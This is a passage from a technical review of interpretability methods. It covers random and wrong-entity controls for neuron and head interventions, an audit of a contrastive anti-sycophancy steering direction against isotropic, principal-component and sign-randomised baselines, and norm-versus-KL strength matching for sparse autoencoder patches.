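Matching random draws on more properties can change the result. For a second kind of draw, Kadir and Sonntag replaced each head with one from the same layer and the same fifth of heads ranked by attention to images. None of the 12 sets beat all 20 layer-matched draws at steering, but four beat all 20 attention-matched draws. In one case, the rank p-value fell from .33 to .048. If none of the sets had an advantage, about 0.6 of them should beat all 20 draws by chance, so four is suggestive. But the sets share many heads, and the attention-matched averages ranged from −0.29 to +0.43. Choosing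 whichever kind of draw produced the better result would be another form of tuning, so researchers should specify the draw in advance.

In the masking test, the main results held whether the random draws were matched by layer or by attention. All four sets chosen by attention from the question's tokens beat every draw, while the four chosen by attention from the last token did not. One other set was significant at the .05 level only with attention-matched draws (p = .048, compared with .095 for layer-matched draws).

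Strict matching can also leave too few candidates. If a layer has few heads that attend strongly to images and the targeted set already contains most of them, the random draw has to include less similar heads. When this happened, Kadir and Sonntag took heads from the nearest fifth. A study that matches closely should therefore report how similar the two arms were.

Twenty draws were too few for two reasons. First, single layer-matched draws had steering scores anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so even an average of 20 was imprecise. Second, with 12 sets tested, Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most .05/12, or about .0042. With 20 draws, a p-value can't be below 1/21, or about .048, so no set could pass, whatever its score. The test needs at least 239 draws, because 1/240 is exactly .05/12.

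Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random groups of neurons for each of two sets. Both sets beat every draw at masking, giving a corrected p-value of .048. That figure understates the result, because the sets scored 0.116 and 0.126 while the random scores had a standard deviation of 0.007. Five other sets had beaten all 20 of their layer-matched draws but would have needed more draws to reach significance after correction.

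Masking random heads may also do too little damage to be a fair comparison, so Kadir and Sonntag built sets that were likely to do general damage when masked, including three whole layers and 400 random heads. None of these sets scored above 0.025. This is stronger evidence that the 100 selected heads mattered for reading the image than more random draws would have been.

### Neurons selected for the wrong entity

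In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. For each of 200 popular entities, they ran Qwen2.5-7B on prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and chose the neuron whose activation was most consistently far from its usual level. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 and left recall about Trump at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

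They then replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activations at that position to an average over entities. Finally, they activated one neuron and checked whether the model's top five predictions included the first token of a correct answer.

| What was activated at "X" | Right answer in the top five |
|---|---|
| The right entity's neuron | 63.3% |
| A different entity's neuron | 1.8% |
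| No neuron, only the average | 1.8% |

The wrong-entity neuron is a much stricter control than a random neuron because it was selected the same way and also responds strongly to a name. It rules out the possibility that activating any entity neuron makes the model guess well.

The targeted arm had an advantage in tuning because Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity and reported the best one. If a wrong neuron succeeded 1.8% of the time at every strength, choosing the best of nine could raise its rate to at most 16.2%, still far below 63.3%. The selection of the 131 neurons is a more serious concern. Yona and colleagues mainly describe a test of suppression, but they also mention a filter in their methods that compares each neuron with a wrong one during activation. If that filter helped to choose the 131, the selection partly determined the result of the later comparison.

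The experiment used only the 109 questions that the model already got right when the name was present. The neuron therefore supplied an identity that the researchers had withheld, which isn't quite a repair. The causal evidence was also weaker in the other six models.

A wrong-entity control can fail if the wrong entity is related to the target. In the neuron list for Qwen2.5-7B, Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, and so do Madrid and Atlético de Madrid. Using one as the control for the other would make a correct diagnosis look no better than the control. It is safer to draw several wrong entities of the same type as the target and exclude any that share a neuron with it.

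### Donor patches from a different question

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) tests donor patches that restore a weakened answer, which is closer to repair. The prompts give a familiar word a new meaning, such as "small means big", and then ask for a synonym of "small". The right answer is now "big", but the usual meaning of "small" favours "tiny". In a neutral version of the prompt, a word with weak associations replaces "small", and the model prefers "big" by a wider margin.

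Wang copied activations from the neutral run into the conflicting one at three positions: the redefined word, its new meaning, and the word in the final question. This restored 92% to 106% of the lost margin in five small models. Wang then kept two of the three activations and took the one for the new meaning from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and the average margin was worse than with no patch.

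Both patches lowered the logit of the tempting wrong answer, by 3.1 to 11.1 with the matching donor and by 5.3 to 13.7 with the wrong donor. But the wrong donor also lowered the right answer's logit by 7.7 to 16.9, while the matching donor changed it by between +0.2 and −7.0. Measuring only the drop in the wrong answer's logit would have made the wrong donor look like the better repair.

Wang points out that the wrong donor in this control may fail just because it brings in the wrong word, since a different item usually has a different right answer. To find out whether the activation carries more than the answer itself, researchers also need a donor from a different item with the same answer.

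For the *Hamlet* question, the three donors would be: "What is the capital of Denmark?", "What is the capital of Nepal?" and "Which city has the Little Mermaid statue?". If the Nepal donor produced "Copenhagen" as often as the Denmark donor, the patch would probably be supplying the request for a capital, which could be a good repair but wouldn't be specific to Denmark. If the Little Mermaid donor worked and the Nepal donor didn't, the patch would be supplying the answer itself, so the result would show where one can insert "Copenhagen" but not why the model had failed to reach it.

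## A truthfulness direction against three kinds of random direction

Researchers who change neurons or heads can draw other neurons or heads for comparison. Adding a direction to the residual stream changes the whole vector, so there are no components to redraw and the random baseline has to use other directions. There are several reasonable ways to draw them, and the result can depend on the choice. *SteerCheck*, an audit from August 2026, tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, resist users who state something false. It compared this direction with 320 random directions of each of three kinds. The direction beat every draw of two kinds and lost to four draws of the third, but those four pointed much the same way as the direction itself.

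### Building the direction from pairs

The direction comes from contrastive activation addition, a method that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used on sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user regardless) and six other behaviours. Each pair of prompts contains the same question and ends in opposite answers, here one that resists the user, $x_i^+$, and one that gives in, $x_i^-$. With $n$ pairs, the direction is

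$$d_i = h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-), \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n d_i, \qquad v = \frac{\bar d}{\lVert \bar d \rVert}$$

where $h(x)$ is the residual stream at the last token of $x$, taken at layer 28 in this audit. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each question and keeps what the pairs have in common. The vector $v$ has length 1, and steering adds $cv$ at every token after the prompt, so the coefficient $c$ sets the strength.

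*SteerCheck* tested the direction on 128 questions by measuring the gap between the logits of the two answers. Steering moved this gap by an average of 4.23 towards the answer that resists the user, which multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{4.23}$, or about 69.

In every pair used to build the direction, the resisting answer began with "No" and the other with "Yes". The average difference therefore includes whatever the model uses to represent "No", as well as anything it uses to represent truth.

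### Why equal norm is not equal dose

Researchers usually give random directions the same length as the tested one. To see why this doesn't give them the same strength, suppose that an intervention changes the logit of token $i$ by $\delta_i$, and that the token's probability was $p_i$ before. The new probability is $p_i e^{\delta_i}$ divided by the sum of these products over all tokens. Putting this into the definition of KL gives

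$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln \sum_i p_i e^{\delta_i} - \sum_i p_i \delta_i \;\approx\; \tfrac12\Bigl[\sum_i p_i\delta_i^2 - \Bigl(\sum_i p_i\delta_i\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The bracket is the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes, so for small changes KL is about half that variance. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also derives this result. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero variance and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

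A small step $cv$ changes the logits roughly in proportion, by $\delta = cJv$. The matrix $J$ records how fast each logit changes with each entry of the activation. Substituting this into the variance gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, c^2\, v^\top F v, \qquad F = J^\top\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\bigr)J,$$

where $p$ is the list of probabilities and $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is a matrix with that list on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. $F$ is called the Fisher information matrix. The number $v^\top F v$ is the variance of the logit changes for a step of length 1 along $v$. For off-target KL, one averages $F$ over the unrelated prompts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, prove the result for steering at intermediate layers.

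Equal norm fixes $c$ but leaves $v^\top F v$ free. Consider a residual stream with only two entries, and let

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = (2,\ 0.2).$$

The vector $g$ gives the rise in the behaviour score per unit step along each entry, so the effect of steering is $c\,v^\top g$.

| | Tested direction (1, 0) | Random direction (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| KL at $c = 0.2$ | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
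| Rise in score at $c = 0.2$ | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| $c$ needed for a KL of 0.1 | 0.22 | 2.24 |
| Rise in score at that $c$ | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At equal norm, the tested direction looks ten times as effective. At equal KL the two tie, so the whole advantage came from the tested direction's stronger effect on the output in general. If $\kappa$ is the matched KL, the effect is

$$\Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v^\top g}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}}.$$

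Differences in sensitivity are far larger in real models. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that $v^\top F v$ was roughly ten million times larger for the most sensitive direction than for the least sensitive. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared perturbations of equal length in the same model and found that directions drawn uniformly at random changed its predictions less than random directions with the correlations of real activations. A baseline matched only on norm is therefore likely to be too easy to beat. The choice of strength control also matters for interventions on sparse autoencoders, which *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) examines.

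### Setting the dose blind

*SteerCheck* matched all directions on off-target KL, which it measured directly instead of using the approximation. For each direction, a search found one coefficient that was too weak and one that was too strong, then narrowed the range until the KL on neutral prompts, measured over 16 tokens, was between 0.09 and 0.11. The search used no sycophancy questions or answer scores, and it was the same for the tested direction and the random ones. *SteerCheck* also recorded a digital fingerprint of every direction before looking at any test output, so nobody could replace an inconvenient draw later.

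Blindness matters because a coefficient can itself carry information. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions steered much better when the coefficient varied with the context, and that on several tasks they came close to directions learned for steering.

Matching KL within a window leaves a small difference in the coefficient $c$. KL grows with the square of $c$, so a direction at a KL of 0.11 can have a coefficient about 11% larger than it would at 0.09.

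### The three random families

The first family is isotropic, meaning that its directions are equally likely to point anywhere. The team drew each entry from a normal distribution and scaled the vector to length 1. The second family consists of random mixtures of the top eight principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. For the third, the team tossed a coin for each pair, reversed its difference $d_i$ on tails, and averaged as before. These sign-randomised directions use the same questions and method as the tested direction, with only the answer labels scrambled.

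The last two columns of the table describe the cosine between the random directions and the tested one.

| Random family | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above 4.23 | Adjusted p | Standard deviation of cosine | Share with cosine of .5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | .0093 | .014 | 0% |
| Top eight components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | .0093 | .338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | .0156 | .577 | 25.3% |

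The team had set a threshold of .01 in advance, with Holm's correction for three families. An earlier screen with 100 draws per family could not have met it, because the smallest possible adjusted p-value was 3/101, or about .03. With 320 draws, the smallest is 3/321, or about .009. The direction narrowly failed against the sign-randomised family, where four draws had larger effects. It would have passed if only two had. Its effect was less than 3% above that family's 95th percentile, so the tolerance in the dose could have changed how many draws exceeded it.

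Isotropic directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the tested direction's effect, which leaves a targeting advantage of 3.11. Any average effect is surprising because an isotropic direction is as likely as its exact opposite, and the two would cancel if the score responded in proportion to the push. The 1.12 must therefore come from a response that doesn't reverse when the direction is reversed. For example, a disturbance in any direction might weaken the model's tendency to agree.

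Nearly all of the tested direction's effect depends on which way it points. The direction moved the score by +4.23, and its exact opposite moved it by −3.90. The generic part of the effect, which is the same for either sign, is half the sum of the two, $(4.23 - 3.90)/2$, or about 0.17, far less than a quarter of the total.

### Alignment leakage

Reversing pairs at random erases the tested direction on average, but a single draw leaves more pairs in one orientation than the other by chance. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and each difference is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 4, perpendicular to the shared part and to all the other individual parts. Each difference then has length 5.

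| Sum over 100 pairs | Shared part | Individual parts combined | Cosine with the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | $3 \times 100 = 300$ | $4 \times \sqrt{100} = 40$ | .99 |
| Random signs, typical draw | $3 \times \sqrt{100} = 30$ | $4 \times \sqrt{100} = 40$ | .60 in size |

Randomising the signs shortens the vector from about 303 to 50. Matching the dose then scales it back up to full strength, including the shared part that survived. Using more pairs doesn't help, because both entries in the second row grow with the square root of the number of pairs.

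The *SteerCheck* team calls this alignment leakage. They predict the standard deviation of the cosine from

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i\,(d_i \cdot v)}{\mathrm{rms}_i\,\lVert d_i \rVert},$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. In the example, $A$ is 3/5. For the tested direction it was .606, against a measured standard deviation of .577. Across 21 combinations of layer, model and behaviour, $A$ correlated with the simulated values at .98, and the leakage was never small, with standard deviations from .44 to .92. All 21 came from two related series of Qwen models.

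The four draws that beat the tested direction had cosine similarities of .80, .86, .87 and .93 with it. The sign-randomised control is strict because a quarter of its draws overlap heavily with the direction they are meant to be a baseline for. A tie with such draws can't show that an unrelated direction would have worked as well.

Leakage doesn't invalidate the rank test's p-value, which is valid if swapping the two answers within any pair would make no difference under the hypothesis being tested. But passing the test would not have established a truthfulness direction, because the original labels also keep every "No" on the same side. A direction that represents only "No" could therefore score higher than the sign-randomised draws.

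This control may be hardest to beat when steering works best. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering succeeds more often when the individual differences point the same way as their average. This agreement also raises $A$. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a shuffled-label control as stricter than random directions with realistic covariance. Leakage could be part of the reason there too. Researchers can check this by computing the cosines from stored activations, without running the model again.

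### Directions at cosine .3

The team also grouped all 960 random directions by their cosine with the tested direction to see how the effect changes with the angle.

| Average cosine with the tested direction | Draws | Effect, as a share of 4.23 |
|---|---|---|
| −.88 | 31 | −80% |
| −.49 | 60 | −17% |
| .00 | 374 | 29% |
| .12 | 53 | 54% |
| .30 | 82 | 73% |
| .49 | 63 | 85% |
| .69 | 55 | 91% |
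| .90 | 26 | 97% |

A direction at cosine .3 has less than a tenth of its squared length along the tested direction, yet it produces almost three-quarters of the effect. Part of this is the response that even unrelated directions produce. Dose matching may account for much of the rest. Suppose a direction has cosine $t$ with the tested one, and the remainder of it changes the output only a tenth as much for the same squared length. The search will then choose a larger coefficient, and the push along the tested direction, as a share of the full push, will be

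$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + 0.1\,(1 - t^2)}},$$

which is .71 for $t = .3$. Under norm matching it would be only .30. This can't be the whole explanation, because the formula gives about −87% at a cosine of −.49, where the measured effect was −17%. The three families also differ in more than their cosines, so the table describes these draws and doesn't isolate the effect of the angle.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a more general reason to expect near-ties. Some directions have almost no effect on later layers, so adding one to a steering vector gives a different vector with almost the same effect. They also used different methods to build two vectors for each of five traits, and found that the two behaved similarly despite low cosines (for truthfulness, −.32 in one model and .08 in the other). This second result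 is harder to interpret, because two vectors would also behave similarly if neither had much effect. For example, two sentiment vectors in Llama scored about the same even though they pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −.54).

A claim about a direction therefore has to specify how precise it is. Isotropic draws can show that steering along the chosen direction works better than steering in unrelated directions, but not that it works better than steering in nearby ones, because in thousands of dimensions the draws almost never land near it. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a direction with norm-matched isotropic ones in a single generation run and concluded that its effects came from its "specific orientation". The comparison can't support a claim that precise, because the random directions had cosines of about 0 ± .02 with the one being tested.

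### The worst-affected questions and new facts

An average gain can hide damage to individual answers, so *SteerCheck* also tested what it calls the protected tail. It sorted the 128 questions by effect and took the seventh-lowest value, roughly the fifth percentile. For the tested direction this value was −1.50, so steering pushed at least seven questions the wrong way by 1.5 or more. *SteerCheck* computed the same value for each random direction, and the tested direction did not significantly beat any of the three families (adjusted p-values between .79 and .97). A direction had to pass on both the average and the tail, so this one failed overall.

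The team next used facts from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, building directions from 512 items and testing them on 1,024 others. In Qwen3-14B, steering raised the average margin for the right answer by 0.37, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 0.90. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, neither the margin nor the accuracy met the team's criteria, and in Gemma-3-27B the margin fell by 0.13. Accuracy did not reliably improve in any of the three models. A higher margin corrects an answer only if it puts the right answer ahead of the wrong one, so a small average rise may change almost no answers.

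### When the user is right

The sycophancy questions can't show whether a model has become more truthful or only more contrary, because the user is always wrong and disagreeing is always correct. The team therefore took 64 facts from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and wrote two prompts for each. In one, the user asserts something false (for illustration, that wood conducts electricity better than copper), and in the mirrored prompt the user asserts the truth. A truthfulness direction and a direction that only opposes the user should both help when the user is wrong, but only the opposing direction should do harm when the user is right.

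The team tested two models with two scores each, one comparing complete answer choices and the other comparing correct and incorrect continuations. All four combinations improved when the user was wrong, so a study without the mirror would have reported four successes. When the user was right, only Qwen3-14B's choice score improved, rising by 3.06. The other three fell by between 0.13 and 0.29, more than the 0.10 the team allowed. Their pattern fits opposition to the user better than factual correction. Qwen's choice score improved in both conditions, but it did not choose more right answers when the user was wrong. It chose the right answer for 51 of the 64 facts before steering and 50 after.

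*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found a milder version of the problem in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Steering with a direction built from disagreement minus agreement cut the model's agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. Before steering, average agreement was 93% for opinions on which the model had endorsed both sides and 96% for correct facts. Steering reduced agreement with the opinions by an average of 89% and with the facts by an average of 14%. The direction therefore did more than make the model disagree indiscriminately, but it was not specific to sycophancy either. Testing only false statements would have missed this, because the model already accepted fewer than 6% of them.

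The trade-off also appears outside steering. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that training models to distrust users can make them reject correct hints. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that giving in to pressure and updating on real evidence relied on overlapping neurons and heads, which may be why it is hard to suppress one without affecting the other. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the effect of an anti-sycophancy direction on self-correction depends on how much the model is allowed to write before it answers.

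### Ratings by people

Scores based on probabilities don't show what a model will write, so three people rated 768 free-text answers from the same 64 pairs of prompts. The table gives the change in the share of correct answers compared with no steering, with one-sided 99% lower bounds in brackets.

| Model | User wrong | User right | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +.016 (−.094) | .000 (.000) | No |
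| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +.172 (.047) | +.031 (−.063) | Yes |

When the user was wrong, steering gave DeepSeek 11 more correct answers out of 64 and Qwen only one more. It did no detectable harm to DeepSeek when the user was right. This reverses the earlier result, in which only a Qwen score passed the mirror check. The model that appears to succeed therefore depends on which of the two measures is used.

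DeepSeek's result compares steering with no steering, so it is good evidence of a repair but much weaker evidence for the diagnosis. The three people also rated 600 answers produced under random directions, but comparing the full set of random directions required an automatic judge for nearly 250,000 answers. The judge agreed poorly with the raters, with an F1 score (averaged over classes) of .56, when the team had required at least .80. According to its unreliable labels, 86% of DeepSeek's steered answers met all the quality criteria, compared with medians of 89% to 91% for the random families. Almost every answer also reached the 64-token limit, so the ratings cover only the openings of what the models might have written.

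### Could any direction have passed?

A direction can fail a strict test because it has no specific effect or because almost nothing would pass the test. A positive control, an intervention that ought to work, helps distinguish these cases. *SteerCheck* used a direction that makes a model continue English text in French. This direction passed on both the average and the tail, against all three families, in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A detoxification direction passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

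The test can therefore be passed, although the version used for these controls may have been easier. Their sign-randomised family reversed exactly 8 pairs in every 16. In the example with shared parts of length 3, this would cancel the shared part and remove the leakage. Real pairs are less uniform, so some alignment probably remains, but the truthfulness direction was compared with a family whose signs were tossed freely. The three passes are also fragile, because they no longer hold if the odds of the two orientations within a pair differ from even by a factor of 1.10.

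A second kind of control uses effects of known size. The team computed the gradient of the behaviour score, the direction in which it rises fastest, and mixed it with a perpendicular direction to get directions with chosen cosines to the gradient. They matched the dose and checked whether the average effect exceeded the 95th percentile of all three families, with 100 draws in each.

| Cosine with the gradient | Average effect | Detected |
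|---|---|---|
| .20 | 4.27 | Yes |
| .15 | 3.94 | No |
| .10 | 3.42 | No |
| .05 | 2.50 | No |

The truthfulness direction had a cosine of .154 with this gradient. The test usually missed planted directions at that level even though they had a large effect, so failing it is weak evidence against the direction. Against isotropic draws alone, a cosine between .05 and .07 would have been enough to pass, even at the stricter .01 threshold. The team didn't run the same check for the tail, so nobody knows how large a benefit that part of the test could have detected.

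Showing that a specific effect is absent requires a different design. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector served as the other's control, and a model scored every answer for both frameworks. They decided beforehand that a difference below 1/12 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be too small to be useful. In all three models, at every positive strength in the main experiment, the upper confidence bound on the difference was below this margin. Prompting for either framework clearly separated the scores, which shows that the scoring could detect a difference.

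The two vectors were interchangeable because most of each represented a request to apply some ethical framework. The part that distinguished them made up only 5 to 8% of their squared length. A comparison with random directions would not have revealed this. A similar control for the truthfulness direction would be a vector built from pairs in which the user is right and the model disagrees anyway. If this vector corrected false claims as well as the original did, there would be little reason to call the original a truthfulness direction.

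### One behaviour, one layer per model

*SteerCheck* measured the relation between cosine and effect for only one behaviour at one layer of Qwen3-14B, and analysed it only after the main result was known. The transfer tests add other models, again with one layer each, so a difference between Qwen and DeepSeek could come from the chosen layers. The dose is matched only for the neutral prompts and the 16 tokens on which it was measured, so two directions that disturb neutral text equally could still disturb a conversation about a disputed fact by different amounts.

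*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in four models. Contrastive directions clearly outperformed norm-matched, label-shuffled and KL-matched controls. But Raj chose the layer where the contrastive direction had the largest effect on validation questions, then ran the controls at that operating point. Testing on fresh questions keeps this search from inflating the contrastive direction's score, but Raj did not run a similar search for the random directions.

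## Matching perturbation size by norm or by change in output

*SteerCheck* matched its directions on off-target KL because directions of equal length can change a model's predictions by very different amounts. There are other ways to give two interventions the same strength, and the choice can change which one looks better. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, from October 2026, compares interventions on the same model, components and sentences while varying only the rule for matching their strength. Its tasks are grammatical, such as choosing between "is" and "are", so its numbers don't describe factual repairs, but anyone testing a repair also has to choose a matching rule.

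### Two versions of one patch

A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + Dz$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, or features. The code $z$ lists how much of each feature the activation contains, and most of its entries are zero. The dictionary in the main test, on Llama-3.1-8B, has 131,072 features.

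The team chose 12 features that influence whether the model continues with "is" or "are". They ran the model on pairs of openings like "The schoolgirl near the iceberg" and "The schoolgirls near the iceberg". To push the first opening (the recipient) towards the answer for the second (the donor), they added a patch to the recipient's activations at every token position $t$ except the first and last:

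$$v_t = D_G\,(z_t^{\text{donor}} - z_t^{\text{recipient}})_G$$

Here $G$ is the group of 12 features. The patch's effect is how much it lowers the logit of the recipient's answer relative to that of the donor's answer. The model's answer changes if the donor's answer ends up with the higher logit.

The same activation can have more than one reasonable code. The team built the reference patch from the code given by the autoencoder's own encoder. For the alternative patch, they kept the encoder's active features but recalculated their amounts to reconstruct the activation more accurately. They then rescaled the alternative to match the reference's strength and measured the gap, the absolute difference between the two effects. The reference isn't known to be the better patch, so a small gap shows only that the two patches have similar effects.

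### Four strength controls

The simplest control multiplies the whole alternative patch by one coefficient, so that its total norm over all positions equals the reference's:

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert v^{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert v^{\text{alt}} \rVert}$$

Another control matches the norm separately at each token position:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\lVert v_t^{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert v_t^{\text{alt}} \rVert}$$

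Suppose the reference perturbation has norms of 3 and 4 at two positions, for a total Euclidean norm of 5, and the alternative has norms of 8 and 6, for a total of 10. Matching the total norm halves the alternative to 4 and 3, which leaves its larger perturbation at the first position, while the reference has its larger one at the second. Matching the norm at each position rescales the alternative to 3 and 4.

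The other two controls match the change in output. Let $p$ be the model's original next-token distribution, $q_{\text{ref}}$ the distribution under the reference patch, and $q_\alpha$ the distribution under the alternative patch multiplied by $\alpha$. Full-output KL matching looks for an $\alpha$ that gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\alpha) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_{\text{ref}}).$$

Answer-excluded matching removes the two answer tokens first and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With $R$ for the remaining tokens and $p_R$ for the rescaled distribution, the condition is

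$$\mathrm{KL}(p_R \,\|\, q_{\alpha,R}) = \mathrm{KL}(p_R \,\|\, q_{\text{ref},R}).$$

No formula gives $\alpha$ for either KL control. The team tried nine values from 0 to 2 for each input, narrowed the range where necessary, and accepted a match within 1% of the target.

### The Llama test

After seeing results on earlier sentences, the team planned a new test with new nouns and decided on the analysis before running the model. The test had 304 usable inputs, and every control could match all of them. The reference patch changed the answer for 175 of them.

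| Control | Mean gap (logits) | Answers changed | Changes lost | Changes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.213 | 181 | 3 | 9 |
| Total norm | 0.181 | 165 | 11 | 1 |
| Norm at each position | 0.134 | 167 | 10 | 2 |
| Full-output KL | 0.021 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer-excluded KL | 0.029 | 173 | 2 | 0 |

Without rescaling, the alternative patch changes six more answers than the reference patch, so it looks slightly stronger. With total-norm matching, it changes ten fewer and looks weaker. With full-output KL matching, the two patches change the same answers. The mean gap differs by 0.160 logits between total-norm and full-output KL matching (95% interval 0.131 to 0.191). The team added the answer-excluded control only after seeing the other results.

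Most of the lost answers were probably lost by small margins. In the schoolgirl example, "is" led "are" by 4.923 logits before patching. The reference patch put "are" ahead by 0.233, while the norm-matched alternative left "is" ahead by 0.034. The alternative's effect was only 5% smaller, but it didn't change the answer. Counting repaired answers can therefore make a small mismatch in strength look like a difference between components, especially if many questions have narrow margins.

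### A task where the order differs

KL matching does not always bring two patches closest together. One test on Gemma 2 2B used openings such as "The female [occupation] beside the [object] could admire", after which the model has to choose between "himself" and "herself". On the 24 inputs that three of the controls could all match, the mean gap was 0.012 for positionwise norm, 0.047 for full-output KL and 0.085 for total norm.

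The geometry of the patches suggests why. The two patches pointed in almost the same direction (average cosine .998) but spread their length differently over the tokens, so positionwise matching made them nearly identical. A single coefficient can't correct that difference, whether it matches norm or change in output. The result covers only 24 of 42 eligible inputs, too few for the team to compute a confidence interval.

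Answer-excluded matching made agreement worse on this task. Although it matched all 40 inputs in the comparison, the mean gap rose from 0.089 to 0.139 (interval for the increase 0.008 to 0.091). Matching two interventions on one measure of output can therefore increase the difference between their effects on the answer.

### Why matching KL on the test question is circular

Full-output KL can be divided into three parts. If $p_A$ is the original probability of the two answers combined,

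$$\mathrm{KL} = K_M + p_A K_A + (1 - p_A) K_R,$$

where $K_M$ measures the change in the answers' combined probability, $K_A$ the shift from one answer to the other, and $K_R$ the change among all other tokens. A repair is supposed to produce $K_A$. Matching full-output KL on the test question therefore partly matches the outcome that the experiment is meant to compare.

Requiring the random arm to match the repair's KL makes the comparison harder to pass when the repair works better. Suppose a model gives "Italy" a probability of 0.6, the correct answer "France" 0.3, and everything else 0.1. One repair changes the first two to 0.5 and 0.4, for a KL of 0.023. A better repair swaps the original two probabilities, for a KL of 0.208. Matching the better repair allows the random arm nine times the KL, or roughly three times the coefficient.

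Excluding the answers has the opposite fault in this example. Neither repair affects the other tokens, so $K_R$ is zero and the random arm gets no budget. In practice a repair usually changes other tokens, but some of those, such as "French" or "Paris", may also reflect the answer. Off-target KL avoids the problem because it uses prompts where the repaired fact doesn't matter.

Choosing a coefficient for each test input requires the model's output on that input under both interventions. The team therefore treats the result as a diagnostic of how much the effects of two patches still differ once their KL is equal. It doesn't show how well a patch would work with a strength fixed beforehand.

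They checked how much this information helps with a harder set of alternatives for Gemma 2 9B, built to point away from the reference but have the same norm at every position. The mean gap on 346 inputs was 0.876 before calibration. A separate coefficient for each input reduced it to 0.046. One shared coefficient chosen on other words reduced it only to 0.704, and the gap grew on 216 inputs. Most of the agreement therefore depended on calibrating with the test inputs.

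### Inputs that cannot be matched

Sometimes no coefficient in the allowed range gives the required KL. For these harder alternatives, the team failed to match 26 of the full set of 504 inputs.

| Inputs | Mean gap before | Mean gap after |
|---|---|---|
| 478 matched | 0.752 | 0.028 |
| All 504, with failures at their best attempt | 0.816 | 0.076 |

The failures had an initial mean gap of 1.975, far above the rest, because the alternative patch had too little influence on the output for those inputs. They make up 5% of the inputs but account for about two-thirds of the remaining gap, so dropping them removes the strongest evidence that the patches differ.

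Widening the search by raising the coefficient limit from 2 to 4 matched 20 of the 26, but their mean gap was still 0.392. The typical coefficient was about 3, and a patch three times as long as the reference may push activations outside their usual range.

Researchers comparing a targeted repair with a random arm should fix the search range in advance, keep every input where matching fails, using the closest match found, and report the number of failures for each arm. They can also calculate bounds on the targeted arm's advantage. Suppose the targeted arm repairs 40 of 100 wrong answers. The random arm matches its strength on 80 of them and repairs 16, while the targeted arm repairs 24 of the same 80. The advantage on matched questions is 8 in 80, or 10 percentage points. At the required strength, the random arm might have repaired anywhere from none to all of the other 20, so the advantage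 over all 100 questions lies between 4 and 24 points.

In Raj's steering experiments, contrastive directions raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, while norm-matched, label-shuffled and KL-matched controls all averaged close to zero. The effect was specific enough that matching by norm and matching by KL led to the same conclusion. Raj matched KL on 48 prompts about other behaviours and succeeded for 94.7% of the attempted controls. The rest could not have changed this conclusion, because even if each had achieved the maximum gain of 1, the control average would have risen by only about 0.05.

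When a random arm is too weak to match the targeted one, researchers can weaken the targeted arm instead. *Strength Controls* did this with one random group of six features in Gemma 2 9B and matched the two arms on 25 of 34 inputs. At equal KL, the targeted features moved the answer margin by 0.730 logits and the random ones by 0.098. This is some evidence that the targeted features have a specific effect, but neither group changed any answers at that strength, so it doesn't show that the advantage would persist in a patch strong enough to change one.

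### Norm matching for weight edits

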